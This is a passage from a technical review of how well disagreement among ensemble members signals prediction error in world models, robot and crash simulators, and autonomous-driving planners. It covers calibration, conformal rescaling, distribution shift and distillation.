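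Adding a measure of how far an input lies from the training data is a possible remedy, but it helped only one of the three types of world model tested. Giving this measure and disagreement equal weight raised the overall rank correlation with error by 0.024 for PreJEPA. When Vakalis applied the same formula to the other two types, the correlation fell from 0.776 to 0.756 for TD-MPC2 and from 0.417 to 0.388 for LeWorldModel. Distance alone had a much lower correlation with error than disagreement did in both (0.521 and 0.140).

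These two results also show that disagreement doesn't always fail on unfamiliar inputs. But they combine situations and actions at several distances from the training data, so part of the correlation may come from separating near cases from far ones. The figures don't show how well disagreement ranks the far cases against each other.

### A robot model with the right ranking and the wrong scale

Disagreement can also rank unfamiliar inputs perfectly and still grow more slowly than the error. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs v²/10 metres to stop from speed v. Suppose the ensemble members have learned stopping distances at speeds near 10 metres per second, where the distance is 10 metres, and extrapolate along straight lines with slopes between 1.95 and 2.05. At 15 metres per second, their predictions span 0.5 metres and their average is 2.5 metres too short. At 30, they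 span 2 metres and their average is 40 metres too short. The span ranks the two speeds correctly because it increases with the error, but the error grows from five times the span to twenty times.

In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) found a similar pattern in a model that predicts the movements of ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The model's developers use it as a simulator for training the robot, and subtract the ensemble's disagreement from the reward so that the robot avoids situations where the model's predictions are unreliable. Each of the published model's five members shares 89% of its parameters with the others, so they aren't separately trained in the sense used here. Singh tested this model and built others, including some with fully separate members. The data were ten 20-second recordings of one robot using one gait on flat ground.

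The models predict in steps of 0.02 seconds, feeding each prediction back in to produce a chain of predictions called a rollout. Over 100 steps, or two seconds, the published ensemble's disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with its error.

This figure pools all steps from all rollouts, so part of it could come from some rollouts being harder than others. Suppose the errors in one rollout are 1 and 2 centimetres, with disagreements of 0.2 and 0.1, and the errors in another are 11 and 12 centimetres, with disagreements of 1.2 and 1.1. The Pearson correlation over the four points is 0.98, even though the step with the larger error in each rollout has the smaller disagreement. Later steps also tend to have more error and more disagreement, which would raise the correlation even if disagreement depended only on the step number.

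Singh separated these effects. Over 368 steps, the Pearson correlation between disagreement and error was 0.605, and 0.596 after a linear correction for the step number. It fell to 0.419, with an interval from 0.318 to 0.576, when he held both the rollout and the step constant. Disagreement therefore gives some information about which moments in a rollout are worse, though less than the pooled figure suggests. An engineer needs the differences between rollouts to decide which situations to distrust, and the differences within a rollout to decide how much of that forecast to use.

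He also compared disagreement with the size of the movement the model predicts, a signal that needs no ensemble. The driving studies in the previous section lack this kind of comparison. On 70 shorter segments with a forecast length of 100 steps, disagreement's correlation with error was higher by 0.28. On 20 longer segments of 368 steps, its lead in Pearson correlation was too small to confirm from the data.

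The size of the disagreement was wrong at every forecast length. If errors are normally distributed and the standard deviation between members is the right size, about 68% of errors lie within one standard deviation. The next table shows the actual shares.

| Ensemble of five | 1 step | 100 steps, members continue from their average | 100 steps, each member continues from its own prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
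| Published model, mostly shared network | 16% | 4.6% | 33% |
| Singh's models, mostly shared network | 36% | 8.2% | 46% |
| Singh's models, separate networks | 50% | 15.3% | 60% |

The published method averages the five predictions and gives every member that average as its next input. Because the members start each step from the same input, their disagreement can't build up as the error does. Letting each member continue from its own prediction removed much of the problem. Separate networks also helped, but they had 3.5 times as many parameters, and with equal numbers of parameters the gain was too small to confirm. The figures for Singh's own models come from only four segments of two recordings. In a test with 20 segments, three separate networks that each continued from their own predictions reached 48%.

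Even after one step, when nothing has built up yet, disagreement was too small in all three ensembles. This is what one would expect if part of the error is shared or due to chance. A learned variance could have covered the chance part, as in a Deep Ensemble, but the published model's variance was useless. Its training draws a random value from the predicted distribution and minimises the squared error of that value. The expected loss is

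(μ − y)² + σ²

which is lowest when σ is zero, however noisy the data are. On artificial data with known noise, this loss made σ 22 times too small, while the negative log-likelihood came within about 2% of the right value.

### Accurate networks with bands that are too narrow

Fully separate networks can have the same problem after a single prediction. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* trained ten networks on 85 simulations to replace a 15-minute simulation of a steel bumper beam hitting a barrier. The networks' inputs included the thicknesses of two steel parts. On five new simulations, their average error was only 2.89%.

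The uncertainty test tracked one point on the front of the beam through 101 moments of the crash. A band of two standard deviations either side of the average prediction should contain about 95% of the true positions, but it contained 42.2%. In the two simulations with the smallest errors, it contained 5% and 6%. Nine of the networks agreed almost perfectly in those two, so the bands were only 2.4 and 3.7 millimetres wide, but all nine had the same bias.

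The tenth network had trained badly, with an average error of 6.69%. On the other three simulations, its predictions differed enough from the others' to widen the bands to 10 or 11 millimetres, which contained 65% to 67% of the true positions. Coverage was therefore better on the simulations where one network was clearly wrong.

A single network with dropout had a larger error (4.50%), but its bands contained all the true positions. The bands averaged 13.75 millimetres wide, which is probably too wide for a 95% target. Five simulations and one point on the beam are too few to rank the two methods in general, but they show that ten networks can be accurate and still badly underestimate their error.

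These robot and crash-simulation tests did not involve road driving, so their numbers may not carry over to it. The closest road result is for X-TRACK, whose 95% regions were also far too small without learned ambiguity.

### Rescaling and conformal prediction

If disagreement ranks errors well but is too small, one can multiply it by a correction factor. The simplest version works as follows.

1. Collect cases with known outcomes that the networks didn't train on.
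2. For each case, divide the error by the disagreement.
3. Choose a factor that is at least as large as the desired share of these ratios.
4. For a new case, multiply the disagreement by this factor to get the expected limit of the error.

The second step uses the true outcome, so the correction needs labels even though measuring the disagreement doesn't. The labels must also come from outside the training data, because errors on the training data may be too small. In Singh's models, the ratio of error to disagreement over 100 steps was about a third lower on training recordings than on new ones.

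Conformal prediction turns this procedure into one with a guarantee. Suppose an engineer has nine labelled cases with ratios of 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.5, 2.0, 2.4, 3.0, 4.0 and 7.0, and wants a limit that holds 80% of the time. With n cases and a target share of 1 − α, the rule is to take the ratio at position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here this is the eighth smallest ratio, 4.0. If the members disagree by 0.6 metres on a new case, the limit is 4.0 × 0.6 = 2.4 metres.

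If the new case comes from the same conditions as the other nine, its unknown ratio is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order, and in eight of them it is no larger than 4.0. More generally, the limit holds with probability at least 1 − α and, if there are no ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). This guarantee holds even if the errors are not normally distributed or the networks are poor.

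Nine cases aren't enough for a 95% limit, because the rule uses the tenth smallest ratio and there are only nine. The engineer would need at least 19 separate cases, and 500 consecutive frames from one drive are closer to one case than to 500.

The guarantee is an average over all cases. If 80% of cars drive straight on and 20% turn, a limit that holds for 90% of the first group and 40% of the second holds for 80% overall. The guarantee also doesn't require disagreement to be informative. If an engineer replaced the disagreement with the same constant for every car, the limits would be equally valid but would all have the same width. A score that ranks errors well makes the limits narrow for easy cases and wide for hard ones.

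Singh tested rescaling on the robot. The published ensemble needed a factor of 6.6 after one step, 31 over 100 steps and 42 over 368, so a single factor couldn't work for all forecast lengths. He fitted a separate factor for each length on nine recordings and tested it on the tenth. The share of errors within one rescaled standard deviation was then within ten percentage points of 68% at all six lengths. Over 100 steps, only 84% of errors were within two rescaled standard deviations instead of 95%, because very large errors were more common than in a normal distribution. Conformal prediction could use a separate factor for the 95% limit, but ten recordings are too few for that.

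The published model may have trained on these recordings, so this result doesn't show how well rescaling works on new ones. Rescaling was less reliable for Singh's own models, which had not seen the test recordings. The overall share within the limits over 100 steps was 67%, almost exactly on target, because limits that were too wide in some cases offset limits that were too narrow in others. In separate checks of individual segments and forecast lengths, only 72 of 180 were close enough to the target. Factors fitted to one model also didn't work for another, so each new model needs its own.

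### What a shift does to the guarantee

The counting argument needs exchangeability, which means that the labelled cases and the new one could have come in any order. A shift in the inputs breaks this. Suppose the nine cases come from dry roads, and on snow every error is twice as large for the same disagreement. The limit of 4.0 then covers only cases whose ratio would have been 2.0 or less on a dry road. Five of the nine cases meet that condition, so coverage falls from 80% to roughly 55%. The engineer wouldn't notice, because the calculation gives a limit of 2.4 metres for a disagreement of 0.6 metres in either weather.

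A shift doesn't always do this damage. If snow doubles both the error and the disagreement, the ratios stay the same and the limits become twice as wide. The danger is greatest when members extrapolate alike, because their errors then grow while their disagreement does not. Kose and colleagues cite earlier work in which corrections fitted on familiar data after training failed to keep uncertainty well calibrated under real shifts.

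The engineer needs labelled cases from the new conditions to restore the guarantee. If a fleet starts work in Ann Arbor, she could refit its factors after enough separate drives there. Until then, she can see whether disagreement is higher than in Moscow, but she can't tell whether it has grown as much as the error.

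## What happens when a driving system acts on disagreement

A driving system can act on disagreement by choosing another path, switching to another model, leaving more room or asking for help. Researchers have tried all four, mostly in simulation. The choice of baseline matters in each case, because an ensemble often predicts better than one network even when the disagreement among its members is ignored.

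### Choosing a path by its worst or average score

In Robust Imitative Planning, Filos and colleagues use the members' log-likelihoods both to measure disagreement and to score possible paths for the car. A further term rewards paths that end near the next navigation goal. One version of the planner looks for the path whose lowest score from any member is highest, and another looks for the path with the highest average score.

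Here is an invented example with three members at a roundabout, leaving out the goal term.

| Candidate path | Members' log-likelihoods | Best | Average | Worst | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut across the central island | −0.5, −9, −11.5 | −0.5 | −7.0 | −11.5 | 22.2 |
| Pass close to a parked car | −1, −1.5, −6.5 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.5 | 6.2 |
| Follow the lane slowly | −4, −3, −5 | −3.0 | −4.0 | −5.0 | 0.7 |

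A planner that used only the first member would drive across the island. One that averaged the members' scores would pass close to the parked car, and one that judged each path by its worst score would follow the lane. Choosing the path with the lowest variance would be a bad rule, since members can also agree that a path is terrible. None of these rules helps if all three members give the island path a high score.

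Filos and colleagues trained the planners on recordings of an autopilot in one town of CARLA, a driving simulator, and tested them on situations missing from the recordings. A run counted as a success only if the car reached its destination without an infraction.

| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Busy town | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network (Deep Imitative Model) | 74.3% | 70.0% | 47.1% | 20.0% |
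| Ensemble, best score | 68.6% | 75.0% | 50.9% | 6.0% |
| Ensemble, average score | 84.3% | 97.5% | 64.5% | 38.0% |
| Ensemble, worst score | 87.1% | 87.5% | 62.7% | 42.0% |

The average and worst-score versions beat the single network everywhere. The optimistic best-score version also used an ensemble but did worse than one network on unusual turns and roundabouts, so having more networks doesn't by itself explain the gains. The largest gains, on hills and roundabouts, are about twice their standard error. The gains on unusual turns and in the busy town are no larger than their standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

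Even the better planners failed on 58% to 62% of roundabout runs. A cautious rule can reject a path to which one ensemble member assigns a low probability, but it can't make up for what none of the members learned about roundabouts.

To test the variance as a warning, the researchers collected 50 crashes for each method and looked at the method's uncertainty four seconds before each crash. They judged the ensemble's variance a useful warning and the single network's negative log-likelihood useless, but they support this with a plot and give no detection rate. The comparison also changes both the number of networks and the type of score, so the ensemble's average log-likelihood might have worked just as well. The variance could still warn of crashes on unfamiliar roads even though it hardly tracked path error on nuScenes, because ranking ordinary errors is a different task.

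When the variance of the chosen path exceeds a threshold, an adaptive version of the planner requests a path from an expert, follows it and learns from it. Engineers set the threshold on validation data, according to how many missed warnings they will accept. In the tests, CARLA's autopilot served as the expert. The success rate rose with the number of demonstrations on the tasks where the planner had done worst. But Filos and colleagues don't compare this with requesting the same number of demonstrations at random moments. Extra demonstrations in roundabouts would probably help however the planner chose the moments. The researchers also warn that the updated networks can forget what they learned earlier.

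### Switching to a different predictor

Sun and colleagues use endpoint variance to choose between two predictors of other cars' movements. The first is the learned network. The second is based on the assumption that drivers want to make progress, stay in their lane and avoid collisions. It learns from recordings how much weight drivers give to each aim, then calculates the path that best serves these aims. It misses many details of human driving, but its paths stay on the road even in unfamiliar places.

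The researchers tested the switch in three ways. They trained the networks on cars leaving a roundabout by one exit and tested them on all exits, trained them on one map and tested them on others, and added noise to the recorded positions. The numbers are average displacement errors in metres.

| Method | New exits | New maps | Noisy positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned predictor only | 2.96 | 1.69 | 7.09 |
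| Planning-based predictor only | 0.80 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| Switch by ensemble disagreement | 1.27 | 0.94 | 2.27 |
| Switch by trained classifier | 0.68 | 0.74 | 1.06 |
| Switch after watching the car for five steps | 0.82 | 0.85 | 1.52 |

Switching from the network to the planning-based predictor when the ensemble disagreed worked far better than always using the network. But always using the planning-based predictor, which needs no ensemble, worked even better in two of the three tests. On familiar data, switching made predictions slightly worse than never switching. In the map test, for example, the error was 0.39 metres instead of 0.37.

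It is also unclear whether switching based on disagreement did better than switching at random. On new exits, random switching in 78% of cases would give the same average error of 1.27 metres, so the answer depends on how often the ensemble's disagreement triggered a switch.

The main problem was that the networks could all make the same error. After training on a single exit, the learned predictor sometimes predicted sharp turns towards that exit for cars heading to another. If all five networks make this error, their predicted endpoints lie close together and the switch stays off. Sun and colleagues suggest that the training algorithm leads the networks to similar solutions despite their different starting weights.

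The classifier learned to recognise bad predictions from their appearance. The researchers labelled a training prediction as bad if its error was more than two standard deviations above the average. They think the classifier picked up on features such as a path that leaves the road or ignores a stop sign. These features also occur at new exits, where even five agreeing networks can predict a path through an obstacle. The classifier would miss a mistake that looks like normal driving.

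### Keeping more distance from pedestrians

Switching requires only a ranking of uncertainties, but a planner that turns uncertainty into a safety distance also requires the size of the uncertainty to be right. *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and constrained trajectory optimisation* (Nayak and Eskandarian, 2025) uses three networks to predict where pedestrians will walk. A robot then plans a path that keeps clear of an ellipse around each predicted position, and the ellipse grows with the standard deviation of the prediction.

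They compared three ways of enforcing the distance. A hard constraint forbids the robot to enter the ellipse. A chance constraint keeps the estimated probability of a collision below a limit. A control barrier function limits how fast the robot may use up its safety margin. With a limit of 20% per step, for example, a margin of 2 metres must still be at least 1.6 metres at the next step.

In simulations with 20 recorded pedestrians, the barrier function gave the shortest routes, averaging 16.8 metres compared with 38.1 for the hard constraint. The robot reached its goal in every run with the barrier function or the hard constraint, but in only 60% of runs with the chance constraint.

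When the planner ignored uncertainty, the robot hit a pedestrian. When it used the ensemble's uncertainty, the robot stayed at least 0.92 metres away and took 20 seconds instead of 17.2. This supports leaving some extra room, but it doesn't show that disagreement helped, because the planner used total variance, which also includes the variance each network predicts. If each network predicts a standard deviation of 30 centimetres and the networks' means differ by a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the total is √(30² + 10²) = 31.6 centimetres, so disagreement adds only 1.6 centimetres. A single network with a learned variance, or a fixed extra margin, might have prevented the same collision, but Nayak and Eskandarian compare the ensemble only with a prediction that has no uncertainty.

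### Many paths from one model

In *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Wintel, Høeg and colleagues (2025) draw 128 paths from a single network instead of using several networks. Their planner, EnDfuser, is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a path for the car, so different noise gives a different path. The extra paths barely slow the planner, which runs at 29.0 frames per second with 128 paths and 29.8 with one.

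Wintel and colleagues call this ensemble diffusion, but all 128 paths come from the same weights, so their spread reflects the range of paths this one model predicts. Suppose the expert in the training data stops at half of all amber lights and drives through the rest at 8 metres per second. A perfectly trained model would return both speeds equally often, with a variance of 16 that further training could not reduce. Five such models, trained separately, would all return the same mix, so their disagreement would be zero.

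Suppose that at an unfamiliar junction each of the five copies predicts the same speed every time, but the speed differs from copy to copy. Paths sampled from one copy would show no spread, however many were drawn. The uncertainty would show only when the copies were compared. Wintel and colleagues acknowledge that their variance can't separate ambiguity from ignorance. They trained EnDfuser three times with different seeds, which would have allowed such a comparison, but they used the copies only to average out chance in the results.

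They added a simple safety rule that stops the car if the variance of the 128 planned speeds exceeds a threshold. They tested it in CARLA on two sets of routes, LAV and the busier Longest6. The driving score is based on the share of each route the car completes, multiplied by a penalty factor for collisions and other infractions. The table gives their results for a threshold of 0.4.

| Routes | Safety rule | Driving score | Collisions with vehicles per km | Timeouts |
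|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAV | off | 76.4 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| LAV | on | 78.1 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Longest6 | off | 62.6 | 1.10 | 0.16 |
| Longest6 | on | 61.9 | 1.02 | 0.20 |

The rule raised the score on LAV by 1.7 points and lowered it on Longest6 by 0.7. Scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 4 to 6 points. If all 27 runs on LAV were independent, the gain would have a standard error of about 1.2 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because only three trained models produced those runs and the researchers chose the threshold by comparing several on the same routes.

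A car that stops often will have fewer collisions because it drives more slowly. Wintel and colleagues tested this effect by making EnDfuser slower everywhere. The larger speed reduction improved the driving score about as much as the safety rule did, but caused more timeouts. They conclude that the rule tends to brake at the right moments. A rule that brakes just as often but at random moments would be a closer comparison.

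They also inspected the 100 moments with the highest variance on Longest6. In 83 of them, the car was interacting with other road users. Seven involved a collision, and another nine involved unsafe driving. The variance therefore identifies busy situations, but judging it as a crash warning also requires knowing how many collisions happened when it was low.

They report that the variance exceeded 0.4 in fewer than 0.001% of about 700,000 frames, or fewer than seven frames. Stopping the car for so few frames could hardly change the collision rate over 36 long routes, so either the percentage is a misprint or the changes on Longest6 are due to chance.

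### Choosing what to learn from

Disagreement can also affect driving indirectly, by determining which examples a network learns from. A false alarm then wastes some training time instead of causing a sudden stop.

*Uncertainty-Guided Never-Ending Learning to Drive* (Lai, Ohn-Bar and colleagues, 2024) trains a driving network on web videos, which don't come with records of the car's position. Five other networks estimate the car's movement from successive images. The average of their estimates serves as the label, and the standard deviation measures their disagreement.

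The system uses this disagreement to find the most uncertain labels, which it smooths by averaging each position with neighbouring ones. It also keeps the images with the highest disagreement in a limited memory so that the driving network can learn from them again. Two separate filters remove unusable images and bad labels using the estimated uncertainty of the car's rotation and the driving network's error, rather than disagreement.

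An image may have high disagreement because it shows a rare and useful situation or because its label is poor, and the system selects both kinds. Smoothing is meant to repair the poor labels, but it could also flatten a real, abrupt turn.

After training on ten cities in succession, with room for 3,000 images in memory, the driving network had an average error of 0.66 metres, compared with 0.76 metres for a method that chose images at random. After ten million web images, the errors were 1.13 and 1.18 metres, respectively. Lai and colleagues write that selection by disagreement outperformed random selection, but the random method also lacked the smoothing and the filters, so the difference can't be credited to disagreement alone.

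*InDRiVE* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) rewards a simulated car for finding situations in which predictions disagree. The car learns a world model, and several small networks use the model's internal description of the scene to predict the next description. The reward is the variance between their predictions. Like the PreJEPA predictors, the networks share one description, so their disagreement can't reveal what that description leaves out.

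Robust Imitative Planning uses the same signal in the opposite way, steering away from paths that even one ensemble member rates poorly. Seeking out disagreement makes sense in a simulator, where a crash hurts no one, but would be dangerous on a public road.

Rewarding a driving system for finding disagreement has a theoretical advantage over rewarding it for finding large prediction errors. Suppose a car ahead turns left or right at random, with equal probability. The prediction error never disappears, so a system that seeks errors could keep returning to watch the car. Separate predictors would eventually all predict equal chances, so the variance between their predictions would fall and a system that seeks disagreement would move on.

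Khanzada and Kwon compare disagreement with two other exploration rewards, using the same world model and amount of driving. One rewards prediction error. The other rewards scenes on which a network fails to reproduce the output of a fixed random network, a sign that the scene is new. After 500,000 steps without a task reward, they tested the cars in a second town. They report that disagreement led to more robust driving there than the other two rewards, and to robust collision avoidance after another 10,000 steps of training with a task reward. The comparison doesn't show how much disagreement improves on random driving.

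The change of town was also mild. Filos and colleagues note that two earlier planners completed nearly all routes in this second town after training in the first, but those planners succeeded in only 8% and 20% of the roundabout runs. The cars in *InDRiVE* could also slow down only by coasting, because the researchers fixed the braking command at zero to keep the set of actions small.

### What an ensemble costs and what distillation loses

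Besides the extra training, five separate networks need five times as much memory as one. They can run in parallel if the car has enough hardware. Otherwise they add a delay, and a car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 1.5 metres in a tenth of a second.

Planning with the ensemble also takes time because Robust Imitative Planning improves a path step by step, and every step requires scores from all members. Filos and colleagues made planning 20 times faster by choosing from 64 fixed paths. This didn't hurt performance in familiar scenes, but it made performance noticeably worse in unfamiliar ones, where the car most needs a good plan.

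Distillation reduces the computation needed by training one small network, the student, to imitate the ensemble. Ettinger, Goel and colleagues at Waymo did this in *Scaling Motion Forecasting Models with Ensemble Distillation* (2024), using up to 28 copies of Wayformer, a network that predicts several paths with probabilities. The next table shows their results on the test set of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Mean average precision (mAP) is higher when a model gives high probabilities to paths close to the true one.

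| Model | minADE (m) | mAP | Computation per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Wayformer network | 0.545 | 0.412 | 1 |
| Ensemble of 20 | 0.549 | 0.446 | 20 |
| Student | 0.546 | 0.438 | 1.36 |

The student achieved about three quarters of the ensemble's gain in mAP with roughly a fifteenth of its computation. (The paper's text gives the saving as more than 20-fold, which doesn't match these figures.) Engineers still have to train the whole ensemble first, so distillation saves computation only in the car.

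The student doesn't learn how much the 20 networks disagree. Each network predicts 64 paths, and a clustering step merges all 1,280 into 64 before the student trains on them. This removes the record of which network predicted which path. Networks that confidently predict different turns can then give the student the same target as networks that each spread their predictions across those turns, so the student can't learn to tell the two cases apart.

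The student may not learn the ensemble's total uncertainty accurately either. Before merging the networks' predictions, Ettinger and colleagues flatten each network's probabilities to give unlikely paths more weight in the student's training. With the setting that worked best, probabilities of 90% and 10% become about 57% and 43%. The student also trains on the true paths, which should correct some of this distortion. The tests measure how accurate the student's predictions are, but not whether its uncertainty is higher when its predictions are worse.

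A student network can learn to predict the ensemble's disagreement if its training target includes the spread of the members' answers as well as their average. Ettinger and colleagues cite a 2019 method by Malinin and two co-authors that preserves uncertainty estimates when distilling image classifiers. But the student is trained on the members' answers only for its training inputs. On a snowy road unlike any of those inputs, an ensemble of five networks might disagree, while the student can only extrapolate how much they would. Its estimate could therefore fail in the situations where engineers most want it.

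### From path error to driving outcome

A smaller displacement error doesn't necessarily make a car drive better. Suppose a pedestrian walks to the edge of a lane and stops. One prediction places her a metre farther back on the pavement, and another a metre inside the lane. The errors are the same size, but the first could lead the car to pass too close and the second could make it brake unnecessarily. Even if a disagreement score predicts the size of the error equally well in both cases, the planner can't use it to identify which mistake is dangerous.

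Tests on recordings also leave out the consequences of the car's own actions. Each recorded scene starts where a human driver had steered the car. In closed loop, the car continues from where its previous decision left it, so a small sideways drift can carry it into positions missing from the training data. Other road users also react to the car, but the pedestrians in Nayak and Eskandarian's simulations followed their recorded paths whatever the robot did. Real pedestrians might step aside or stop.

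The results of Filos and colleagues show that methods can rank differently on recordings than when they have to drive. On nuScenes recordings from Boston, the average displacement error of a single planned path was 3.64 metres for one network, 3.53 for the best-score ensemble, 3.39 for the average version and 3.29 for the worst-score version. The best-score ensemble came closer to recorded human driving than the single network did, but in the simulator it completed fewer unusual turns and only 6% of roundabout runs, compared with the single network's 20%. The average version had a larger error on the recordings than the worst-score version but a higher success rate on hills in the simulator. The roads and the training data differ between the two tests, so the comparison doesn't directly measure how displacement error affects driving.

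Sun and colleagues measured only prediction errors, and they note that a better prediction doesn't necessarily improve the robot's behaviour. If their switch replaces a prediction that puts a car three metres from its true position with a more accurate one, the average error falls, but if that car is turning away, the robot may drive as before. A half-metre error for a car about to merge could matter much more.
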